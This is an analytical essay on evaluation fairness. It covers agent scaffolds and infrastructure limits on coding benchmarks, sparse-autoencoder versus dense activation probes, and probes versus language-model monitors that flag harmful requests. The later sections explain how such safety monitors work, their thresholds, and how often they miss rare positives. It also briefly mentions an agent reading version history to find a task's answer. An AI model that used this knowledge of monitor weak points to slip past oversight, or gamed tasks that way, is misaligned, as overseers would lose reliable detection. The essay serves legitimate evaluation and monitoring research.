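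On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Larger gaps appear when one scaffold suits the task poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite a result from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an independent project, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when it moved from SWE-Agent, which is built for coding, to a general-purpose scaffold. Several of their other examples come from developers reporting improvements to their own scaffolds, who have a reason to publish large gains.

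There is also good evidence that the choice of scaffold can have only a small effect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial products with the default scaffolds of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure was the time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat the default in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat it in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

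Morph also reports a test by the Belgian research centre imec, which ran two open models in three scaffolds on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. All six combinations solved between 28 and 33 tasks, but their costs varied much more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex solved 33 tasks for $22.80 of computing time, and Claude Code solved 32 for $45.00.

These results suggest that replacing a weak or unsuitable scaffold with a good one can make a large difference, though the choice between two competent scaffolds may matter little.

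### When the machine changes the test

Two agents with the same model and scaffold can score differently because they run on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks in its runs failed because of infrastructure errors.

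The cause was how Anthropic enforced the recommendations. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. The software that manages containers has one setting for the guaranteed amount of resources and another for the hard limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The official leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes.

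Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It reports error rates for three of the settings.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

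Raising resources from 1x to 3x cut errors by 3.7 points but hardly changed success rates, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. The extra resources made the test more reliable without making it noticeably easier.

Above 3x, however, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

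At this point, the limit affects what the benchmark measures. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing standard data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore rewards economical solutions, while a generous one rewards good use of the available resources. These are different abilities, and both are reasonable to test.

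Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, though its size varied. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising the memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models, and it did not report whether the limits changed the ranking of any two models. Even so, the results show that comparing scores from different machines is risky. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

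It also recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels do not differ significantly. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for all providers, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

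Both scores are valid. The 62.7% measures how Astra performs under conditions that other models can share, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with its developer's support. Comparing the 99.9% with a rival's Standard score would be a mistake, because the rival might also improve with software designed for it.

Evaluators disagree about which kind of score to prefer. CAIS runs every model in one scaffold to make the comparison fair. The programmer Simon Willison similarly says that giving every model the same system prompt, as one SWE-bench leaderboard does, matters for fairness but leaves the quality of the different scaffolds unmeasured. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to measure the limits of current capability.

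Testing a model with a common scaffold can seriously underestimate its ability. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the HAL team tested Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which measures whether agents can reproduce scientific results. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with theirs. The team checked his results and declared the benchmark solved.

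The case for strong elicitation is convincing when a safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, because an underestimate of this kind could be a serious error. The case is weaker for ranking models, because one model's scaffold may have had much more tuning than another's.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which separates the scoring of outputs from their generation. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Generation, which includes prompts and inference settings, can vary with the purpose. Evaluators should hold it constant to compare models on a given prompt, and adapt it to find out what a model can do. The guidance formally excludes agents, although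 it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

The rule works well for the ARC-AGI-3 pair, where the purpose determines which score to use. It also helps with CORE-Bench, where Carlini's scaffold had its largest advantage after the team fixed some grading errors. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the grading fixes. A fair comparison would regrade the old attempts with the corrected rules.

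The rule is less helpful for Anthropic's experiment. A memory limit is not part of the scoring, so the rule seems to let it vary, but a generous limit changes which solutions are possible. The same is true of access to a project's version history, which can let an agent look up the answer to a programming task instead of working it out. Agent evaluations need a third category for the task environment, which should stay the same for every model in a comparison even when prompts and tools differ.

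To guard against excessive tuning, the guidance also suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On SWE-bench Pro's public set, that would leave roughly 146 to 219 tasks, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.4 to 4.1 points. Many of the differences in dispute are about that size, so evaluators who want to elicit each model's best performance may need larger benchmarks.

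### Running every model in every scaffold

In a crossed design, evaluators run every model in every scaffold, on the same tasks and machine, so they don't have to choose one scaffold. They can then see how much of a difference in scores comes from the model, how much from the scaffold, and how much from how well the two work together. The smallest crossed design has two models and two scaffolds.

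CAIS's results for two OpenAI models provide a real example. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Pro tasks solved.

| | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain from Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 |
| Lead of GPT-5.4 | 13.1 | 2.6 | |

The model effect is GPT-5.4's average lead over the two scaffolds:

(13.1 + 2.6) / 2 = 7.85 points.

The scaffold effect is the average gain from Codex over the two models:

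(4.2 + 14.7) / 2 = 9.45 points.

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, which equals the difference between the two leads:

14.7 − 4.2 = 13.1 − 2.6 = 10.5 points.

If the interaction were zero, Codex would help both models equally, and GPT-5.4 would have the same lead in either scaffold. But the interaction is larger than both average effects. GPT-5.4 leads by about 13 points with a plain command line and by less than 3 with Codex, so calling it "7.85 points better" would be misleading.

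The interaction is probably not just noise. If the four scores were independent, its standard error would be about 3.7 points, and the estimate would be almost three standard errors from zero. CAIS also tested a third model, GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 38.3% with Terminus-2 and 50.7% with Codex. It scored higher than nano with Terminus-2 and lower with Codex, but both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

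The same method works for larger grids. In Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the total variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. The interaction share includes random variation between runs. Their scaffold-to-model ratio of 7.8 is lower than the first two shares would suggest because it adds the interaction to both of them.

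These shares describe only the models and scaffolds in the grid. Adding a very weak scaffold would increase the scaffold's share without adding any information about the models, so evaluators should include only scaffolds that people would plausibly use. They should also publish the individual scores, because a reader who has already chosen Codex needs the Codex scores more than an average over both scaffolds.

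Cost limits how many combinations evaluators can test, but a small grid need not be expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their final runs at about $216. Evaluators with a larger budget could also run each combination at the recommended memory and at three times that amount, to check whether a model's lead depends on how much memory it gets.

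## Sparse autoencoder probes against well-tuned simpler probes

Settings also matter for monitors, and they are central to a dispute over whether probes work better on a model's raw activations or on features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from them.

An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its encoder turns the activation h into a list z, whose entries are called features. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and each column of the matrix D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training on large amounts of unlabelled text minimises the average of

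‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs fix the number of active features instead. A typical SAE might have 131,000 features, with an average of 114 active on each token.

A single number in a raw activation vector rarely means anything on its own, because models spread each concept over many numbers. SAE features are often easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models.

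Researchers had a reason to expect better probes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A dense probe reads the raw activations and has to fit a weight for each of several thousand numbers. With 50 labelled examples, many sets of weights will separate the training data perfectly, and most of them will do worse on new data. If one SAE feature already tracks the concept, a probe on SAE features needs little more than that feature. The SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so it cannot add information about the text. Any advantage has to come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from.

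### 113 datasets and four difficult regimes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used the open model Gemma-2-9B.

1. They ran the model on each text and saved the activation of the last token at layer 20, where dense probes did best.
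2. They trained five kinds of dense probe: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
3. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through an SAE and compared each feature's average value on positive and negative training examples. They kept the k features with the largest differences, with k set to 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those.
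4. They tried ten settings for each kind of probe and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. For logistic regression, the settings covered ten orders of magnitude of regularisation strength. They then measured AUROC on a test set, which had 1,945 examples on average.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, adding SAE probes slightly lowered performance. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised, because a helpful starting point matters less when data is plentiful. They therefore also tested four harder regimes.

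| Regime | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe worse than logistic regression on average |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered, for example by translation | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

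One of the covariate-shift tasks suggests why SAE probes struggled. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so the probe built on it failed too. The researchers tested covariate shift on only eight datasets, so it is the least thoroughly studied regime. The other results held up on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, apart from a few datasets on which SAE probes did well.

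SAE features had one clear success. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often contradicted the labels of CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, and that the labels often looked wrong. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences contradicted about 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote contradicted the dataset.

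### Adding a new probe to a set of candidates

Kantamneni and colleagues tested settings with scarce data and class imbalance using a form of pooled selection they call the "quiver of arrows". It measures how much a practitioner who already has the dense probes would gain by adding the SAE probes.

Let P be the set of dense probes and P′ the same set with SAE probes added. For each dataset, the researchers pick the probe in P with the best validation AUROC and record its test AUROC, then do the same for P′. The value of the new probes is the difference:

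gain = AUROC_test(best of P′ on validation) − AUROC_test(best of P on validation).

Suppose the best dense probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. The practitioner would switch to the SAE probe because of its higher validation score and lose 0.01 on test data. If the SAE probe had scored only 0.90 on validation data, the practitioner would have kept the dense probe, and the gain would be zero whatever the SAE probe's test score.

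With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. This test's main strength is that it prevents researchers from training many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test set. It works only if validation data resembles test data, so label noise and covariate shift required a direct comparison between two probes.

The test is slightly biased against SAE probes, because each extra candidate makes it more likely that one will score best on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the best SAE probe also did worse than the baseline when they compared the two directly.

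The researchers tuned both sides by similar amounts, trying 50 configurations of dense probes (five kinds with ten settings each) and 60 of SAE probes (three SAE sizes, two values of k and ten settings). But they favored dense probes by picking the layer that suited them and by stopping at 128 SAE features, although performance on almost every dataset kept rising up to the 512 they tried in a preliminary experiment. They also chose which SAEs to use partly by their test scores, which gives SAE probes a small unfair advantage.

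### How a stronger baseline shrank the gain from pooling

All of these probes use only the last token, but the relevant information may come earlier, as when a message opens with a threat and ends with a polite farewell. Token pooling combines information from the whole text. One form, max-pooling, takes each feature's highest value across all tokens. This works well for SAE features, which are usually zero until their concept appears, but poorly for raw activations, because the highest value of a number with no clear meaning provides little information about the text.

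Attention pooling is a better option for dense probes. Let x_t be the activation at token t. The probe learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ_t w_t (x_t · v), where w_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q).

The vector v scores each token, as an ordinary probe would, and q determines how much weight each token gets.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes reading the last token beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they won on 19.6%. When SAE and dense baseline probes could both choose between last-token and pooled versions, with attention pooling for the dense probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but its results table has 46 rows, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

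AUROCs from four of these datasets show how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |

When the third column is included, SAEs trail clearly on the first two tasks, are level on happy tweets and keep a small lead on entertainment news. A researcher with only the first two columns would conclude that SAEs help on all four tasks.

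### The studies that favour SAE probes

The first positive evidence came from Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. Anthropic published their note, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, in October 2024 and asked readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. On synthetic test data, max-pooled SAE features matched or slightly beat raw activations. On prompts written by humans, raw activations were slightly ahead. SAE features had their largest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into other languages or encoded as base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations.

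Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the raw activations, which is another case where identical settings favour one method. They suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of probe but did not try it. Their SAEs had also trained on extra biology text, which gave them an advantage on this task.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a stronger result for SAE probes on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each SAE feature over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all the resulting features. These probes beat a simple word-count baseline and dense probes, but the dense probes used only the last token.

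Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, made a more thorough attempt to strengthen the baseline. Working at OpenAI, they trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token dense probes, although they did worse on sentiment when training data was scarce. Max-pooling or averaging the raw activations over tokens lowered performance. They did not report results for attention-pooled dense probes, so the baseline could still have been too weak. Under distribution shift, SAE probes generalised worse than dense ones in two of the four cases they examined.

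| Study | What the SAE probe read | What the dense probe read | Better probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token | Last token | Dense |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | All tokens | All tokens, with attention | Dense on most datasets |
| Bricken and colleagues | All tokens | Last token or all tokens, max-pooled | Depended on the test data |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All tokens | Last token | SAE |
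| Tillman and Mossing | All tokens | Last token | SAE on most tasks |

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, considers why the papers disagree. A pooled SAE probe can beat a last-token dense probe and still lose to a dense probe with attention pooling, so Gallifant and colleagues' result need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues'. The survey cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline, since the studies also differ in models, data, feature selection and classifiers.

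Some direct tests are still missing. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting max-pooled features to ones and zeros made SAE probes worse, but they did not try Gallifant and colleagues' full method, which sums each feature over the text and keeps all of them. Gallifant and colleagues did not try attention-pooled dense probes on their own tasks. On current evidence, a dense probe with attention pooling is the better default for a team that knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe, but see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want one set of interpretable features for many questions, including ones they have not thought of yet.

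### How much extra tuning is worth

Even when two methods are equally good, the one with the larger tuning budget will tend to look better. Suppose a researcher tries n independent configurations, and F(x) is the probability that any one of them scores x or less. The best of the n scores at most x only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^n. The expected best score is therefore

E[best of n] = ∫ x dF(x)^n.

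If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ + c_n σ, where c_n depends only on the number of trials. The table gives the expected gain over an average configuration when σ is 0.01 AUROC.

| Trials (n) | c_n | Expected gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.022 |

If a team tries 50 configurations of its own method and 5 of the baseline, its method should lead by about 0.01 even if the two are equally good. Real configurations are usually not fully independent, because neighbouring settings give similar scores, so 50 trials may be equivalent to fewer than 50 independent draws.

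Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed a way to make such differences visible in *Show Your Work* (2019). Researchers report the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one they used, estimated from the trials they have already run. With B trials sorted from worst to best, the estimate is

Σ_i v_i [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n],

where v_i is the score of the i-th trial. For instance, four trials scoring 0.80, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.90 have an average of 0.843. For a budget of two trials, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 0.863. Plotting this estimate for two methods shows whether one leads at every budget or only after a long search.

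### Gains that last and gains that disappear

The gain from tuning has two parts. Some configurations really are better, and their advantage should persist on new data. Others only look better because they happen to suit the validation examples. If the true differences and the measurement errors both follow normal distributions, the share of the gain that persists is

r = σ²_true / (σ²_true + σ²_noise).

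The table applies this to the same example, keeping the total standard deviation at 0.01.

| Share of variance that is real | Best of 50, on new data | Best of 5, on new data | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fresh test set therefore removes selection noise but does not make the comparison fair. In the first row, the whole lead remains on new data even though it comes from extra tuning. Only a similar search for the baseline would show that tuning caused the lead.

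Tillman and Mossing's harassment test had 149 positives and 373 negatives. An AUROC of 0.90 on that many examples has a standard error of about 0.018, though comparing probes on the same examples cancels part of this error. Their paper also describes training and test sets but no separate validation set, so some of the advantage of their chosen settings may be selection noise.

A gain can also be too large to be noise and still depend on a weak baseline. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five published improvements to small language models in one implementation. Adding a gate to the attention layers of the plain model reduced its loss, or prediction error, by 0.019 nats, while repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.004. Sengupta then compared 16 combinations of the five improvements, each with two seeds. Averaged over these, the gate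 increased the loss by 0.002 nats, which was within the margin of error. The gate had helped a plain model but added almost nothing, on average, to models that already had other improvements. (To keep the size of the model similar, Sengupta made other layers narrower, so a gate added at no such cost might do better.)

### Optimiser, regularisation, early stopping and layer

Logistic regression is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and different optimisers should reach essentially the same fit if they run for long enough. Tillman and Mossing used different optimisers for raw activations and SAE features, but they ran both to convergence. Convergence is less reassuring for small neural networks and attention-pooled probes, which can reach different solutions depending on the learning rate and the seed. Researchers who compare these probes should tune the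 learning rate for each and repeat the runs with different seeds.

Wen and colleagues tuned the learning rate of a common baseline and showed that the same problem has distorted comparisons of optimisers. Sengupta tuned the learning rate separately for two optimisers and arrived at 0.002 for AdamW, the standard choice, and 0.016 for Muon, which is newer.

Regularisation discourages large weights to keep a probe from fitting noise in its training data. L2 regularisation shrinks all the weights, while L1 pushes many of them to exactly zero, which suits an SAE probe that should rely on a few features. Tillman and Mossing saw no difference between L1 and L2, but SAE and dense probes worked best with different regularisation strengths. The best value of C, which is larger when regularisation is weaker, was 0.1 for SAE probes and 0.001 for dense ones, so a shared default would have been a poor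 choice for at least one of them.

Early stopping ends training when validation performance stops improving. Like regularisation, it limits overfitting, but it also adds hidden trials. A team that checks its probe after each of 20 rounds of training and keeps the best version has chosen among 20 candidates, which gives it an advantage over a team that reports only the final version. The advantage is smaller than 20 independent trials would give, because the candidates are highly correlated, but both methods should still follow the same stopping rule.

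The best layer also varies. Dense probes worked best at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, while Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about three-quarters of the way through GPT-4o was roughly optimal. Gallifant and colleagues usually got the best results from SAE features in the middle layers. A fair comparison requires choosing the layer separately for each method on validation data and counting every layer tried as part of the tuning budget.

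### Matching trials, compute or effort

Equal numbers of trials make sense when each trial takes about the same amount of compute and the methods have similar numbers of settings to tune. Ten trials cover the single setting of a logistic regression well, but ten random combinations barely sample the eight settings of the boosted trees in Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

When methods require different amounts of compute, it is better to match compute, but deciding what to include is difficult. Training a probe on SAE features takes little compute, but Tillman and Mossing trained the SAE on about 144 billion tokens. If a developer has already trained an SAE and uses it for hundreds of monitors, each monitor's share of that compute is small. A team that would have to train an SAE for a single monitor should count all of it, and give the dense probe an equal budget for more labelled data or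 a wider search.

*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares language model training recipes by total compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. This comparison exposed a flaw in judging methods by how fast they improve with scale. If the smallest model in a series is badly trained, the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. The paper's example is EuroLLM-1.7B, which scored below one of the paper's baseline models despite using 13 times as much compute.

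Researcher effort is the hardest thing to match, and it probably mattered most in the SAE dispute. Giving last-token dense probes 500 trials instead of 50 would not have produced attention pooling, because the search did not include it and someone had to think of it and build it. Kantamneni and colleagues report that some of their early findings in favour of SAEs disappeared once they worked harder on the baselines, and they conclude that researchers should put equivalent effort into SAEs and baselines. Teams can approximate this by recording the variants they tried for each method, or by asking someone who favours the baseline to tune it.

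Shared reference baselines reduce the problem, since one group can tune a baseline carefully and others can reuse it. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models of four sizes on nine main datasets with a single tuned recipe, and published the code, logs and intermediate versions of the models. They also checked the recipe against existing models from Hugging Face. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on two web datasets.

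| Training recipe | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 350 billion tokens | 0.506 | 0.541 |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, 300 billion tokens | 0.548 | 0.567 |

FineWeb-Edu is the better dataset under either recipe. But a researcher who trained on C4 with the tuned recipe and compared the result with Hugging Face's published score for FineWeb-Edu would find C4 ahead by 0.007.

A shared baseline still needs checking at the scale where people will use it. The MixtureVitae dataset ranked near the bottom for the smallest models but close to FineWeb-Edu for the largest. Nezhurina and colleagues tuned their recipe only on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, at one model size, so a dataset that needs different settings could do better than it did in their results.

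## Activation probes against language-model monitors

A developer with a well-tuned probe still has to decide whether to use it, since a second language model could read the same conversations and flag the dangerous ones instead.

### How the two monitors work and what they cost

A language-model monitor processes the whole conversation again, along with instructions on what to look for. Developers can prompt an existing model or fine-tune one (continue its training on labelled examples). A prompted monitor needs only new instructions to look for a new target. A probe needs labelled examples for every target, but it adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the monitored model already produced.

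*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many arithmetic operations each method needs per token of text. The probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000. A language-model monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion.

These estimates leave out training, and they assume that the 70-billion-parameter model is already answering the user. The probe reads layer 31 of 80, so a team that ran the model only for its activations would need roughly 31/80 of a full pass. That is about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the 8-billion-parameter monitor uses.

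*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) also tested a hybrid that reuses the monitored model's computation up to the last layer and retrains only that layer as a classifier. Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential, but the study uses illustrative figures of 0.1% of the monitored model's cost for a probe and 4.25% for the hybrid. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%.

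### What three comparisons held equal

McKenzie and colleagues tested monitors for "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Cunningham and colleagues tested monitors for attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. The table shows how far each study equalised the conditions.

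| | McKenzie and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Same for probes and fine-tuned monitors | Same 70,000 prompts for all trained monitors | Used only for probes |
| Prompt effort | Best of four templates for each model | One prompt | One prompt, kept after trying eight others |
| Model size | Probe on a 70B model; fine-tuned monitors up to 12B, prompted ones up to 70B | Probe on the largest model; fine-tuned monitors of five sizes | Probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash; monitors were Flash Lite, Flash and Pro |
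| Computation | Estimated, not matched | Illustrative estimates, not matched | Estimated, not matched |
| Threshold | Same false-alarm rate for all | Same range of false-alarm rates for all | Tuned for probes, fixed for monitors |

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages and tested them on six other datasets. The attention-pooled probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.877 for the prompted 8-billion-parameter monitor and 0.929 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Another table in the paper lists 0.916 and 0.970 for these two monitors, so the margins are uncertain, but the larger monitor outperforms the probe on both sets of figures.

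For technical reasons, the researchers did not fine-tune the two largest models, so their experiment cannot show whether a probe matches a fine-tuned monitor the same size as the model the probe reads. Cunningham and colleagues included such a monitor, and it outperformed their probes. Their best probes ranked between standalone classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The hybrid did about as well as a classifier that used 25%.

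Even with shared training data, the small classifiers may have been at a disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues started from models trained on text in proportion to their size, and note that much longer training might favour small models. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem with Gemma-3-12B, which generalised worse than a smaller Llama model after fine-tuning, possibly because they had not tuned its settings enough.

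### Thresholds and rare events

AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. A monitor that handles millions of conversations may need a false-alarm rate below 1%, but that range contributes at most 0.01 to AUROC. A monitor that detects 90% of positives throughout that range gains only 0.009 over one that detects none, and the weaker monitor can offset this by detecting more positives at unacceptably high false-alarm rates.

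The choice of metric affected the ranking in McKenzie and colleagues' study. The attention probe had a higher AUROC than the prompted 8-billion-parameter monitor, but the monitor detected more high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, the best probe detected 43% of them and the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced ordinary AUROC with a version that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Up to a constant, it is

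∫ (detection rate) d log(false-alarm rate).

The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They considered detection at a single false-alarm rate too noisy.

False alarms matter especially because the target behaviour is usually rare. Suppose one item in 10,000 is positive, and a monitor detects 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. A million items contain 100 positives and 999,900 negatives.

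| | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 100 | 90 |
| Negatives | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, 99% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets this way. Balancing does not affect the detection or false-alarm rates, but it makes the flags look far more reliable than they would be in use.

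Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity 2. In an earlier version of the paper, a missed attack counted 1. The table gives the error in percent under both weightings.

| Monitor | Missed attack counts 5 | Missed attack counts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 1.32 |
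| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21 | 0.94 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71 | 1.78 |

The probe performs worse than Flash and Pro in the first column, which contains the paper's main results, and better than both in the second. The main results therefore do not support a caption's claim that the probes outperform language models.

The reversal is partly due to how the monitors report their results. A probe gives a score, so the researchers could choose a threshold for each weighting. When missed attacks counted less, the probe's false-alarm rate on short, ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, while the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. The language models answered only yes or no, so their error rates stayed the same. A fairer test would get a score from each language model and tune its threshold too. McKenzie and colleagues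 got such a score by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two possible verdicts.

Kramár and colleagues also trained every probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the best validation result. Across probe designs, this reduced test error relative to a typical seed by a mean of 0.8 points and a median of 0.3. The gap between Flash and the selected probe in the first column is 0.6 points. The paper's error bars don't show whether that gap is real, because the probe's error bars reflect variation between seeds, while Flash's reflect uncertainty from the limited test set.

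### Two-stage systems at equal cost

A probe and a language model can also work together. The probe scores everything and forwards some items to the more expensive monitor. If the probe costs c₁ per item, the monitor costs c₂, and the probe forwards a share f, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

If a large monitor uses one unit of compute per item and a probe forwards 5% of items to it, the two-stage system uses an average of 0.05 units per item plus the probe's own compute. A fair comparison is with any other system that uses about 0.05 units per item, such as a small monitor that reads every item. Running the large monitor on a random 5% of items would use about the same compute but miss at least 95% of the positives on average. If the 5% forwarded by the probe contains 95% of the positives and the large monitor detects 90% of those, the two-stage system finds 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of all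 positives. To do better, the small monitor has to find more than 85.5% at the same final false-alarm rate.

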